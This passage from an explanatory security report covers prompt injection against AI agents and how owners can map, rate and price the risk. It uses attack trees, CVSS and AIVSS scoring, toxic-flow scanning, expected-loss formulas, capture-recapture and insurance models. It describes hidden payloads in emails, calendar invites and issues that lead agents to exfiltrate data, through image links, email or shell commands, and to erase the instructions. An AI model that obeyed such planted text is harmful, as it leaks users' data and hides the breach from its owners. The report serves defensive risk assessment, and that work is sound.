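Victims may not know either, because covert attacks leave no sign in the agent's reply and an attacker can try to remove other evidence. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes a criminal tool that hides a payload in a calendar invitation. The payload instructs the agent to upload data to the attacker and then delete the instructions. Unit 42 rates payloads by what they are meant to do, partly because defenders have little information about which ones succeed.

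### Why are there so few confirmed losses?

Proofpoint suspects that criminals have little reason to switch to attacking AI systems while deceiving people still works so well. Google similarly argues that injection hasn't been worth the effort, because it used to be difficult and compromised AI systems often didn't reliably carry out the attacker's instructions. If so, agents are fairly safe for now, but that could change as they get access to more accounts and money. In July 2026, Proofpoint found that software for putting payloads in emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages was already on sale, with subscriptions from about $150 a month.

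Alternatively, losses may be more common than the public record suggests. The Cline attack became known after the intruder published a package that thousands of people could download. The Alibaba prompts were discovered because a developer's routine requests stopped working. A payload that copied one person's inbox and let the agent finish its task would cause no obvious disruption, and a scan of public web pages wouldn't find it.

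The web scans suggest that mass attacks through public pages are rare, since they found very few attempts to steal data among more than a billion pages. They provide almost no evidence about targeted attacks through emails, shared documents or private repositories. For those channels, the lack of reported losses could mean either that there are few attacks or that many go unnoticed.

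## How can the attack paths of one deployment be mapped and rated?

A company can work out what an attacker could do after getting text into its agent's context, and which of those possibilities to deal with first, even though it can't look up how often attackers will target the agent. The methods below all start from one deployment, meaning a model together with its tools, data and permissions.

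### Why rate the deployment and not the model?

Suppose two companies use the same language model. One has it summarise public web pages and gives it no passwords. The other lets it read customers' emails and run commands on the live bookings database. A planted instruction might fool the model equally often at both companies, but at the first it would spoil a summary, while at the second it could expose every customer's records.

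Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, describe a deployment by six parts, S = (M, C, D, T, A, H). M is the model, C is the software that assembles its context, D is the data the agent can reach, and T is the agent's tools. A is the agent's authority, such as permission to change a database as well as read it. H covers human oversight and incident response. The two companies share M and differ in almost everything else. A benchmark's attack success rate applies to one M combined with the testers' choice of the other five parts.

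Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also write risk as a function of exposure, feasibility for the attacker, impact, the maturity of the defences, and how well the owner could reconstruct an incident. They don't define the function, so it can serve as a checklist but can't produce a number. Their priority table rates document assistants, coding assistants and email agents all "high", so an owner can't use it to compare two coding agents.

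Checking each component on its own misses most of the danger, because the capabilities an attacker needs are usually spread over several. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou et al., 2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers for the three capabilities in the lethal trifecta. It confirmed that 128 could bring in outside text, 155 could read private data and 96 could send data out, but only two could do all three. A review of one server at a time would find only those two, but there are about 1.9 million ways to combine one server from each group (128 × 155 × 96).

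Zhao and colleagues then built ten toolchains, nine of which combined tools from separate servers, and planted a payload in material that the first tool would read. They ran each toolchain ten times in Cursor with approval requests turned off. Nine of the ten toolchains leaked private data at least once, and the attack succeeded in 36 of the 100 trials. The one that never leaked combined tools for fetching web pages, reading work plans and creating folders in a music collection, and the researchers think the model had no natural reason to use these together.

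Whether an attack succeeds still depends on the model. In a second test, on a chain that fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each leaked the data in most attempts. Zhao and colleagues used only three styles of payload, so a more persistent attacker might have done better against the first two models.

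### Drawing the map

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) offers a full procedure, based on a risk assessment guide from the US standards agency NIST. The paper demonstrates it on an invented deployment of OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent. In this example, a developer runs an online booking platform alone, has OpenClaw on a personal computer, and gives it orders through the messaging app Telegram. The agent can run shell commands, browse the web, query the platform's live database, and read and answer customers' support emails.

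The analyst first draws a data-flow diagram, which shows the programs, the data stores and the routes between them. The diagram also marks trust boundaries, the points where data passes from one party's control to another's, as when a stranger's email reaches the agent. The analyst then uses the diagram to list the assets that need protection. This deployment has seven, including the API keys, the messaging accounts and the database.

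Next, the analyst decides who or what might cause harm. Van hamme and colleagues choose a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and an accident with no attacker. For each asset, the owner then rates how much damage would follow from disclosing it, altering it or making it unavailable. A Low impact is limited and easy to recover from, a Moderate one takes effort and resources to repair, and a High one means major disruption or loss. This analysis produces nine specific harms, eight of them rated High.

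The analyst draws an attack tree for each harm. The harm is at the top, and below it are the objectives the attacker must achieve. Each objective has one or more techniques, and each technique has vectors, the concrete ways of using it in this system. For the theft of customer records by another customer, the tree looks roughly like this:

- Manipulate the agent
  - through instructions hidden in a support email or its attachment
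- Get the data out
  - with a shell command that contacts the attacker's server
  - by email
  - in the address of an image in a Telegram reply
  - in the address of a link in a Telegram reply

The attacker needs both objectives but only one vector for each.

The last step is to rate how likely each vector is to work, which takes two judgements. Capability fit compares the attacker's ability with the skill the vector requires. Residual success is the chance that the vector works despite the existing controls. A lookup table combines the two:

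| Capability fit | Residual success: Low | Residual success: Moderate | Residual success: High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

Within each objective, the analyst takes the highest rating, because the attacker can choose the easiest vector. Across objectives, the analyst takes the lowest, because the attacker has to achieve all of them and the hardest one limits the attack. The result is the likelihood for the whole tree:

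likelihood = the minimum, over objectives, of the maximum over each objective's vectors

The risk is this likelihood multiplied by the impact, with Low counted as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3, so it ranges from 1 to 9.

### The stolen customer records

In the default deployment, the malicious customer sends a support email with hidden instructions in an attachment. The agent reads it, queries the database for other customers' records and sends them out. Manipulating the agent and getting the data out are both rated High. The impact is also High because the law protects personal data. The risk is 3 × 3 = 9.

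The developer then makes OpenClaw run its shell commands in a sandboxed container with no network access, so a command that contacts the attacker's server now fails. But OpenClaw's messaging tool runs outside the container and can still send email. The agent can also put the records in an image address in its Telegram reply, and the app will load the image without a click. The easiest exit is still rated High, so the risk is still 9.

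Van hamme and colleagues add two controls for the remaining exits. An allow-list restricts whom the agent can email, and output cleaning removes or rewrites web addresses containing encoded data before a reply reaches Telegram. They now rate every exit Low. Manipulating the agent is still rated High, because the agent has to read customers' emails. The overall likelihood is the lower of the two objectives' ratings, so the risk falls to 1 × 3 = 3.

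| Exit | Default | Container without network | With allow-list and output cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Email | Open | Open | Approved recipients only |
| Image address in a Telegram reply | Open | Open | Closed |
| Link in a Telegram reply | Needs a click | Needs a click | Closed |
| Risk | 9 | 9 | 3 |

The final rating looks too low, because two exits may still be open. The first is the agent's replies to customers. The agent has to answer customers, so its allow-list must include their addresses, and the attacker is a customer. The attacker could therefore write a payload that tells the agent to include the records in its reply. The second is the browser, which Van hamme and colleagues note also runs outside the container and can carry data out. Neither of the added controls would stop it from opening a URL that contains the records. Their account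 of the case doesn't address either possibility. If either exit is open, the risk is still 9.

An incomplete attack tree produces a number that makes the deployment look safer than it is, and the analyst can't tell from that number that a branch is missing. Van hamme and colleagues accept that a tree is only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the lists of known attacks behind it. But they point out that the structure makes a gap easy to repair, because the analyst can add a newly discovered exit under one objective and see which harms it affects.

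The container also doesn't prevent two other harms in the case study, because both involve the database, which the agent needs to do its work. In one, a planted instruction makes the agent run a query so large that the booking platform stops responding. Limiting the time and resource use of queries lowers that risk from 9 to 3. In the other, which needs no attacker, the developer asks the agent to cancel old unpaid bookings, but the agent leaves out the payment condition and cancels the paid ones too. Giving the agent read-only access lowers that risk from 6 to 3, but the agent could then no longer cancel bookings.

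### What does the weakest-link rating leave out?

The container closed one of the four listed exits without changing the rating. That is reasonable if the attacker will try them all, but it hides that fewer paths remain. Van hamme and colleagues therefore recommend a second view, the full attack surface, which includes every feasible vector and can reveal several comparable paths that together pose a serious risk. They give no formula or score for this view, and all their OpenClaw ratings use the weakest-link rule.

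The rule can understate risk. In the earlier example of parallel weaknesses, an attacker with a 30% chance at each of three independent exits has about a 66% chance that at least one works, but the rule uses 30%. The rule can also overstate risk. If the attacker has a 50% chance of manipulating the agent and, independently, a 50% chance of getting the data out, the chance of doing both is 25%, but the rule uses 50%. Van hamme and colleagues mention only the first error. The two errors may partly cancel out, but an analyst with only Low, Moderate and High ratings can't tell by how much.

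The scale is also coarse because a harm with High impact can only score 3, 6 or 9. Eight of the nine harms in the case study have High impact, so their risk can't fall below 3. A control that barely lowers the likelihood of a theft to Low therefore gets the same score as one that makes the theft impossible.

A single judgement can also move a rating by a whole step. The malicious customer has low technical ability. If getting the data out takes moderate skill, the capability fit is Moderate, and strong controls reduce the vector to Low. If it takes little skill, the fit is High, and the lookup table rates the vector Moderate even with the strongest controls, so the final risk would be 6 instead of 3. Van hamme and colleagues seem to have assumed moderate skill, although they also write that the attack needs no technical sophistication beyond a convincing message.

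In the case study, the owner rates the impact of accidental damage to the database as Moderate, but the risk calculation for the cancelled bookings uses High because the method takes the worst impact rating across all causes. With the owner's rating for accidents, the risk would have been 4 instead of 6.

Van hamme and colleagues chose coarse scales to avoid false precision, and they record each rating so that others can challenge it. They suggest using test results to calibrate the likelihoods. This would help, but analysts would still need to use judgement. For example, an analyst could use the attack success rates measured for Claude Fable 5.1 to justify a likelihood of Low or High, depending on the attacker they have in mind.

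### What do scores for single flaws miss?

Most companies already use CVSS, the standard severity scale, to decide which software flaws to fix first. A CVSS score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage it does. In version 3.1, the first part comes from a short formula:

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV depends on whether the attacker can work over a network or must be closer, AC on how complex the attack is, PR on the privileges the attacker needs, and UI on whether a user must act. The highest possible result is 3.89.

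CVSS describes one flaw at a time, so it doesn't fit attacks that depend on a combination of flaws or permissions. For example, the attack on Copilot's approval settings depended on its permission to write project files, but that permission would have had no score of its own. CVSS 3.1 also has only two levels of attack complexity, too few to separate a payload that works once in 1,000 tries from one that works half the time. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) cites an earlier finding that CVSS scores vary too little between individual attacks on language models to be much use in ranking them.

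Nagaraja and Bahsi keep CVSS but apply it to whole paths. They draw attack trees for a hospital assistant and give each step the exploitability score of a similar, publicly recorded flaw. They take the highest score where the attacker has alternatives and the lowest where the attacker needs several steps, much as MATRA does. They add the impact only once, at the top of the tree, so that they don't count the same harm several times in a long chain.

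In their prompt injection path, the attacker must first control what reaches the model. The five ways to do this score from 2.07 for a stolen API key to 3.89 for taking over a user's computer. The injection itself also scores 3.89, so the whole path scores 3.89. Adding 3.60 for false medical guidance gives 7.5 out of 10 after rounding up.

The tree makes it easier to see when a fix won't help. Stronger login checks reduce the score for hijacking a user's account from 2.84 to 1.23, but the path's score stays at 3.89 because the attacker can still take over the computer.

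However, the path doesn't fit most of the attacks in this report. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that an attacker must first control the prompt channel for indirect injection as well as direct injection, but somebody who plants text in a web page or an email doesn't need a stolen account or a compromised computer. An owner who relied on this tree could spend money blocking all five preconditions and still leave the indirect route open. The borrowed scores are another weakness, since some come from flaws that only resemble the step being rated.

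### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP has a scoring system for agents called AIVSS, now at version 0.8, which starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what the agent can do. An assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, such as its autonomy, its tools and its memory between sessions. With F as the total, the score is:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × t) × m

Here t depends on whether anyone has exploited the flaw and is normally 0.97. The value of m ranges from 1 for weak safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones. In one of OWASP's examples, an employee poisons the documents that a public relations agent consults. The flaw has a CVSS score of 5.8 and the agent's factors add up to 7.5, so the AIVSS score is 8.9. With strong safeguards it would be 5.9.

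OWASP warns that patching a flaw without restricting the agent may hardly lower the AIVSS score. If a partial patch reduced the CVSS score in this example from 5.8 to 2.0, the AIVSS score would fall only from 8.9 to 7.8. This small drop fits the argument for limiting what an agent can do, but it results partly from the formula, which would give this agent 7.3 even for a flaw with a CVSS score of zero.

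The uplift also gives similar scores to flaws of very different severity. In eight of OWASP's worked examples, CVSS scores of 5.8 to 9.4 become AIVSS scores of 8.9 to 10.0. OWASP tells users to compare only the broad severity bands and never to average the scores. AIVSS also rates one vulnerability at a time, so an owner can't add up the results to get the risk from a whole deployment.

### Tools that look for dangerous combinations

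Drawing trees by hand is slow, and a tree can go out of date as soon as the agent's owner adds a tool. In July 2025, Invariant Labs (2025), a research group within the security company Snyk, introduced an automated method called toxic flow analysis. An agent can combine its tools in ways its developer never planned, so Invariant Labs argues that a review has to consider every combination. An agent with 20 tools has more than a million possible combinations.

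The method makes this manageable by labelling the tools that bring in untrusted text, those that handle sensitive data and those that could send data out. It builds a graph of the possible sequences of tool calls, looks for sequences that pass through all three kinds of tool in that order, and scores them. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* stresses that no step in such a sequence has to be malicious. In the GitHub attack from the start of this report, for example, the agent read an issue, read a repository and opened a pull request, which are all ordinary jobs for a coding agent.

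Invariant Labs released a preview of toxic flow analysis in a scanner that has since become Snyk's *Agent Scan*. The scanner searches a computer for agents' configuration files, connects to the MCP servers listed there and retrieves their tool descriptions. Connecting runs whatever command the configuration file contains, which can be risky, so the scanner asks for consent first. In April 2026, the technology consultancy Thoughtworks put the technique in its "Assess" category and noted in *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026) that the risks now go beyond MCP.

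A tool's description can be a poor guide to what the tool does. Zhao and colleagues flagged 5,666 tools as potentially risky from their descriptions, but could confirm a dangerous capability in only 1,062 after running them. A scanner that relied on descriptions alone might therefore raise about four false alarms for every real one. The true ratio is probably lower, because some servers needed accounts or equipment that the researchers didn't have. A scan of tools could also miss exits that aren't tools, such as the image address in a Telegram reply.

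Newer systems try to test the paths as well as find them. *AgentLens* (2026) builds a graph of one agent, including its existing safeguards, and traces paths from where untrusted text enters to the operations that could do harm. A language model then writes test payloads for those paths. An owner could replace some of the expert guesses in an attack tree with the results, though a failed attack rules out only the attacker tested.

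Other projects map attack paths automatically. *ThreatForest* (2026) uses several AI agents to generate attack trees. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes ATAG, which extends an older tool for mapping attacks on computer networks so that it also covers language model agents.

*MCPHunt* (2026) looks for leaks between tools when there is no attacker. It plants fake credentials in an agent's data, gives the agent ordinary work and searches its tool calls for the fakes. If a fake password from one server appears in a call to another, that route belongs on the owner's data-flow diagram.

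## How can total exposure be estimated as a number?

An attack tree like MATRA's can rate a harm 3 or 9, but it can't tell an owner how many breaches to expect in a year or how much money to set aside for them. For attackers who scatter payloads and wait for agents to find them, the basic estimate is a multiplication:

expected loss = items read × hostile share × success rate × loss per success

Items read is the number of pieces of outside text, such as emails, web pages and GitHub issues, that reach the agents in a given period. The hostile share is the fraction of those items that contain a payload meant to do harm. The success rate is the chance that an agent carries out the attack after reading a hostile item, and the loss per success is the average cost of a breach. Multiplying the first three inputs gives the expected number of breaches.

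### Which inputs have data?

An owner can use the agents' logs to count the items the agents have read. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers use similar records, such as the number of calls to a model provider. Insurers usually rely on company size or revenue, which can't distinguish a firm that occasionally uses AI to summarise internal documents from one that runs fleets of customer service agents.

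The hostile share has the poorest data, because the scans of the public web have no counterpart for emails, shared documents or private repositories.

An owner has to choose a published success rate that fits the formula. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports on 33,814 runs with a planted injection. The agent read the injected text in 53.4% of the runs, and the injection caused a failure in 20.4% of those, or about 11% of all runs. The formula counts items that agents read, so 20.4% is the right rate. Using 11% would underestimate the number of breaches by almost half.

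Fixed attacks can also give a much too low rate, as Anthropic's tests showed. *CART* (2026) reworks fixed test cases, and the new versions made the largest difference where the originals had almost never worked. It is also a mistake to infer a high rate from one successful attack, because, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out, an input that triggers a failure doesn't show how often the failure happens.

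Trout and colleagues know of few if any public incident databases that give costs in dollars, so they suggest estimating the loss per success from similar incidents without AI. A leaked customer list costs a company about the same whether an agent or an employee leaked it. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), which rates attacks on personal assistants, uses bands instead of an average: no loss, under $100, under $1,000, under $10,000, and $10,000 or more. These bands suit a private user, but a company's worst losses would all fall into the top band.

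A few very large losses can also dominate the average. Suppose 99 breaches in 100 cost $20,000 each and the other costs $10 million. The average is about $120,000, and the rare breach accounts for more than four-fifths of it. A company that had suffered ten breaches would probably not have seen a large one, so it would estimate an average of $20,000 from its own records.

### A fleet of 1,000 agents

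The numbers in this example are illustrative. A company runs 1,000 agents, each of which reads 200 outside items a day for 250 days a year. Together they read 50 million items a year. If one item in a million is hostile, the agents encounter 50 payloads a year. If each payload has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, the company can expect 50 × 0.005 = 0.25 breaches a year, or one every four years on average.

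If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one breach in a year is:

1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

If there are ten times as many hostile items, the agents encounter 500 payloads. The expected number of breaches rises to 2.5, and the chance of at least one breach rises to about 92%.

Doubling any one input doubles the expected number of breaches, but some inputs are more uncertain than others. The table varies one input at a time over a plausible range and keeps the others at their original values. The hostile share ranges from the web scans' rate for attempted theft to their rate for planted instructions of any kind. The success rate ranges from Claude Fable 5.1's 0.1% on fixed payloads to the 3.2% average in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed.

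| Input | Range | Expected breaches a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items read | 40 to 60 million | 0.20 to 0.30 | 18% to 26% |
| Hostile share | 1 in 120 million to 1 in 124,000 | 0.002 to 2.0 | 0.2% to 87% |
| Success rate | 0.1% to 3.2% | 0.05 to 1.6 | 5% to 80% |

The hostile share affects the estimate most because its range spans a factor of almost 1,000. The top of that range is too high for the web, where most planted instructions are harmless, but could be too low for an inbox that attackers write to directly.

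Using only the middle estimate of the hostile share can understate the risk. Suppose the owner thinks the share is equally likely to be one in ten million, one in a million or one in 100,000. The chance of a breach is then 2%, 22% or 92%. The average is 39%, compared with 22% from the middle estimate alone.

### What if one payload works everywhere?

So far the estimate has treated the 50 payloads as independent. Suppose instead that they all use one template, which works either on every agent in the fleet or on none. If the template has a 0.5% chance of working, the expected number of breaches is still 0.25, but the company now has a 99.5% chance of no breaches and a 0.5% chance of 50.

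| | Independent payloads | One shared template |
|---|---|---|
| Expected breaches a year | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance of at least one | 22% | 0.5% |
| Most breaches in 95% of years | 1 | 0 |
| Most breaches in 99.9% of years | 3 | 50 |

An average of 0.25 breaches a year can mean one breach every four years or 50 breaches at once every 200 years. Many companies could recover from an occasional breach, but 50 at once might put them out of business. The chance of at least one breach is also misleading, because it makes the shared template look much safer.

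A clean record is weak evidence that this kind of risk is low. With a shared template and the same 0.5% chance each year, the company would have a 95% chance of going ten years without a breach, compared with 8% with independent payloads.

Real fleets probably fall between these extremes. Some attack templates work across many models and tasks, but the same payload can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. An owner whose agents all use the same model for similar work should assume many of the agents' failures will happen together.

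Insurers call this accumulation risk, and it is worse for them than for any one company. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies with fleets like this one and expects an average of 250 breaches a year. If all the attempts are independent, the yearly total will usually be within a few dozen of that average, and the insurer can set its prices accordingly. If the outcome for every company depends on one template, the average is the same, but the insurer will see no breaches in 199 years out of 200 and 50,000 in the other.

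Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so one flaw could affect many policyholders at once. Many developers keep a second provider in reserve, which would help in an outage but might not stop a payload that works on both providers' models. Trout and colleagues also worry about payloads that spread from agent to agent and about flaws in common standards such as MCP. Researchers have shown that such attacks are possible, but none has caused a major loss.

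*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this concentration as the one really new problem for insurers. Ordinary insurance works because most customers don't claim in the same year, but a failure at a shared provider could make many of them claim at once. The paper found no public insurance product that covers such losses across many companies. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers currently exclude some of these losses and cap policies in the tens of millions of dollars.

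Dependence also matters inside one company when its agents pass messages to each other. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that a payload in a response from an outside service succeeded 44% of the time, while attacks that cascaded from one agent to others succeeded 28% of the time. But the cascading attacks did the most damage per success, because one compromised agent could bring down the whole system. If a single compromise cost $10,000 and a cascade cost $100,000 (both invented figures), the expected loss per attempt would be $4,400 for the outside-service attack and $28,000 for the cascade, so ranking them by success rate would put the less costly attack first.

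### Attackers who choose their target

An attacker who wants a particular company's data picks the inbox or repository and decides how often to try, rather than waiting for an agent to come across a web page. The hostile share is an average over everything the agents read, so it barely reflects the risk from this kind of attacker. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also list attackers who plant outside content separately from those who make many queries and learn from the responses, though they note that one person can do both.

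Targeted attacks need their own estimate:

expected loss = chance of being targeted × chance of success within the available tries × loss per success

The chance of success here should come from adaptive tests, because they better represent a determined attacker. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained several open models to resist injection, then tested them against both fixed and adaptive attacks. Fixed attacks on one benchmark succeeded 0.43 to 2.24% of the time on average, depending on the model. Automated attackers that could revise a payload about 250 times succeeded on 0 to 10% of the tasks they tried. The two tests used different sets of tasks, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

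Suppose the company with 1,000 agents has a 10% chance each year of attracting a capable attacker, who has a 60% chance of eventually succeeding. The chance of a targeted breach is then 6% a year. If a targeted breach would cost $2 million because the attacker goes after the most valuable data, the expected loss is $120,000 a year. The company also expects 0.25 untargeted breaches a year from scattered payloads, which add $12,500 if each costs $50,000. With these invented figures, targeted attacks cause about nine-tenths of the expected loss, even though a targeted breach is much less likely than an untargeted one.

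The two estimates also change for different reasons. If the company doubles its fleet, its agents read twice as many scattered payloads but may not attract more targeted attackers. Giving one existing agent access to the payroll may attract more targeted attackers, even though the agent reads no more items than before.

Detection matters more for targeted attacks because each failed attempt can give the attacker away. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of alerting the owner, who then blocks the attacker. The attacker has about a 17% chance of succeeding before being detected. With 200 unnoticed attempts, the chance would be 87%. Both figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, but the tests of Claude models showed that this is often wrong.

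### How much has testing missed?

Measured success rates cover only the attacks that somebody thought to try. Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many weaknesses nobody has found yet. Biologists use it to count animals, such as the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then count the marked fish in a second catch. If few are marked, the lake probably holds many more fish than they have caught.

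Suppose two teams test the same agent separately. One finds 20 weaknesses, the other finds 15, and five are on both lists. The second team found five of the first team's 20, or a quarter. If it found the same share of all weaknesses, its 15 are a quarter of the total, which is therefore 60:

total = (first team's finds × second team's finds) / finds in common = (20 × 15) / 5 = 60

The teams found 30 different weaknesses between them (20 + 15 − 5), so about half of the estimated 60 are still unknown.

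The estimate depends heavily on the small number of weaknesses that both teams found. With three shared weaknesses instead of five, it would be 100, and with eight it would be about 38. If the teams share none, the formula divides by zero. *Context Engineering* (2026) describes a standard correction, named after Chapman, that avoids this by adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result. It gives 55 for the example above. But *Context Engineering* also applies the correction to two reviews that found zero and 12 defects, and gets a total of 12. That would mean the second review missed nothing, which nobody could know from a first review that found nothing.

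The basic method makes four assumptions, and tests of agents can break all of them:

- The agent stays the same between the two tests. A vendor may update the model after the first team reports.
- The teams work independently. If both start from the same public collection of payloads, they will find many of the same weaknesses, and the estimate will be too low. If they divide the work, with one testing email and the other testing repositories, it will be too high.
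- Every weakness is equally easy to find.
- The teams can tell when they have found the same weakness.

Assuming that all weaknesses are equally easy to find can make the estimate far too low. Suppose an agent has 20 obvious weaknesses and 100 obscure ones, and each team finds 15 of the obvious ones and five of the obscure ones. If chance alone determines which ones they find, the teams will share about 11 obvious weaknesses and probably no obscure ones. Each team has found 20, so the formula gives a total of about 36, when the true number is 120. Together the teams have found about 29 weaknesses, which is about a quarter of the total, but the estimate would lead them to think they had found most of them.

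*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes statistical models for these cases, where some bugs are easier to find than others, some testers are better than others, or both. These models need more data than the basic formula. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates in software inspections at four inspectors. An owner with two teams can still use the basic formula as a warning, since a small overlap between their findings suggests that a third team would find a lot more. A large overlap is weaker evidence that little is left to find, because both teams may have looked only in the obvious places.

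### When is an attack a repeat?

Automated attackers make it harder to say what counts as one weakness. PIPETTE (November 2026) shows how much the number of successful attacks can differ from the number of distinct ideas behind them.

He and colleagues ran two existing attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had seen.

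PISmith's collection was larger but produced the weaker defence. In the worst of the three tests, attacks succeeded on 47.5% of tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's collection, compared with 27.5% against the copy trained on the smaller one. PISmith's collection also did worse in two of three further comparisons, which used another training method, another model or both.

He and colleagues suspected that the tools were repeating themselves. When a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it can get more reward by rewording the trick than by looking for a new one. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, which a tool can produce by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

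To check, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a smaller set of strategies. They scored, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies explained a separate group of attacks. The score should keep rising if a tool keeps finding new strategies. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after an early stage. The researchers' own tool, which earns extra reward for a strategy it hasn't used before, reached about 0.60. It also collected the most attacks, 8,299. The same training on those attacks cut the worst result to 20%, so a large collection is fine if it contains enough different strategies.

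The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but limited. Each test covered 40 tasks, so the difference between 47.5% and 27.5% is only eight tasks and could be partly due to chance. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that the researchers chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model, so the rates are higher than they would be on ordinary tasks. Nobody has compared the strategy scores with human judgements, and He and colleagues don't claim that repetition is the only cause of the gap.

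A capture-recapture estimate depends on what the teams count. Two tools will almost never write the same payload, so counting payloads gives almost no overlap and an enormous estimate. Very broad categories give too much overlap and an estimate that is too low. *SoK* (2026) sorts payloads into six classes by how attackers construct them, and suggests measuring a test by the classes it covers instead of the number of prompts. This is useful for checking that testers haven't ignored a whole type of attack. But if two teams each cover all six classes, the overlap is complete and the estimate of what they missed is zero.

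*AutoPI* (2026) warns that a tool that generates attacks from a list of techniques will score well when the variety of its attacks is measured against the same list. *AutoPI* therefore also compares the attack texts directly, after replacing names, account numbers and the attacker's goal with placeholders. It compares attackers on equal numbers of successful attacks, since a larger sample will usually contain more techniques.

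### Counting what remains or estimating the next surprise

Some researchers doubt that it makes sense to estimate the number of unknown weaknesses. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that the number in ordinary software is effectively unlimited. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can determine how every program will behave, and Spring extends this to vulnerabilities, which are a kind of behaviour. Whether a behaviour counts as a vulnerability also depends on what the owner meant to allow. If there are always more vulnerabilities to find, a total of 60 means very little, and owners should focus on fast patches and systems that survive a breach.

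An unlimited number of weaknesses can still carry a limited risk if most of them almost never come up. The Good-Turing method uses the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind. If testers run 1,000 sessions and 40 kinds of failure each appear in just one of them, that chance is about 40/1,000, or 4%.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea for developers who check results as they go and decide when to stop. Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first good result would normally make the statistics too optimistic. The paper's method gives an upper limit that stays valid no matter when the developer stops, with 95% confidence in the paper's tests.

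They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, where a language model had identified 538 kinds of failure. It took 3,045 sessions on average to bring the limit below 10%. Developers could reduce the number of careful labels to 896 by using a cheaper automated judge for most of the labeling, but they then needed 8,943 sessions. Even with a limit of 10%, new kinds of failure could initially appear in up to 100 sessions a day in a fleet that runs 1,000 a day.

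The method also assumes that test sessions resemble real use or differ from it in a known way. That may be reasonable for agents' own mistakes, which were the subject of the test, but it is much less reasonable for prompt injection, because attackers look for situations that testers left out. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies similar statistics to situations that a system has encountered too rarely, which could at least show an owner where those gaps are.

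### Loss models from security and insurance

FAIR, or Factor Analysis of Information Risk, is an established method for expressing security risks in money. It splits risk into how often losses occur and how large they are. The frequency depends on how often attackers act and how often they succeed. In the fleet example, the agents' 50 encounters with payloads are the attacks, and 0.5% is their success rate. Analysts usually enter a range for each part and run a simulation thousands of times to get a spread of possible losses.

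*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) applies FAIR to AI systems. It separates primary losses, such as lost work, from secondary ones, such as fines and court judgments, which it estimates with separate models. The result is a value at risk, the loss that a company should not exceed at a stated probability. For prompt injection, this figure depends heavily on the probability chosen. With the shared template described earlier, the fleet has no breaches in 95% of years, so its value at risk is zero at 95% but equals the cost of 50 breaches at 99.9%.

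Trout and colleagues propose a similar formula for pricing insurance, which multiplies an incident's severity, its probability and the amount of use. The insurer then adjusts the result for the system's design, the customer's industry and accumulation risk, and adds a profit margin. With an adjusted expected loss of $100,000 and a 20% margin, the premium would be $100,000 / 0.8 = $125,000.

Because there are so few past claims, the report suggests that insurers use tests instead. Performance tests can estimate how often a system fails in normal use, and red teaming, in which testers attack the system, can show how bad a failure could be. Tests also describe the customer's current system rather than an industry average from several years ago. But no test of the agent can show how many attackers will attempt prompt injection. Some of the report's contributors, including its lead author, work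 for a company that insures AI agents, so they have an interest in concluding that insurers can price this risk.

The policies on sale don't fill that gap. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mostly public descriptions, and found none that expressly covered or excluded the lethal trifecta. They think the owner should first remove one of the trifecta's three parts, and that insurers should ask about it before offering a policy. They had no figures for how often customers claim or how much, because insurers haven't published any for these products.

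They also cite a companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents, which found little relation between what insurers cover and what goes wrong. Seven insurance products expressly covered losses from a model's gradual decline in accuracy, which caused none of the incidents, while three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent type. An insurance policy for a risk is therefore weak evidence that anyone has measured that risk.

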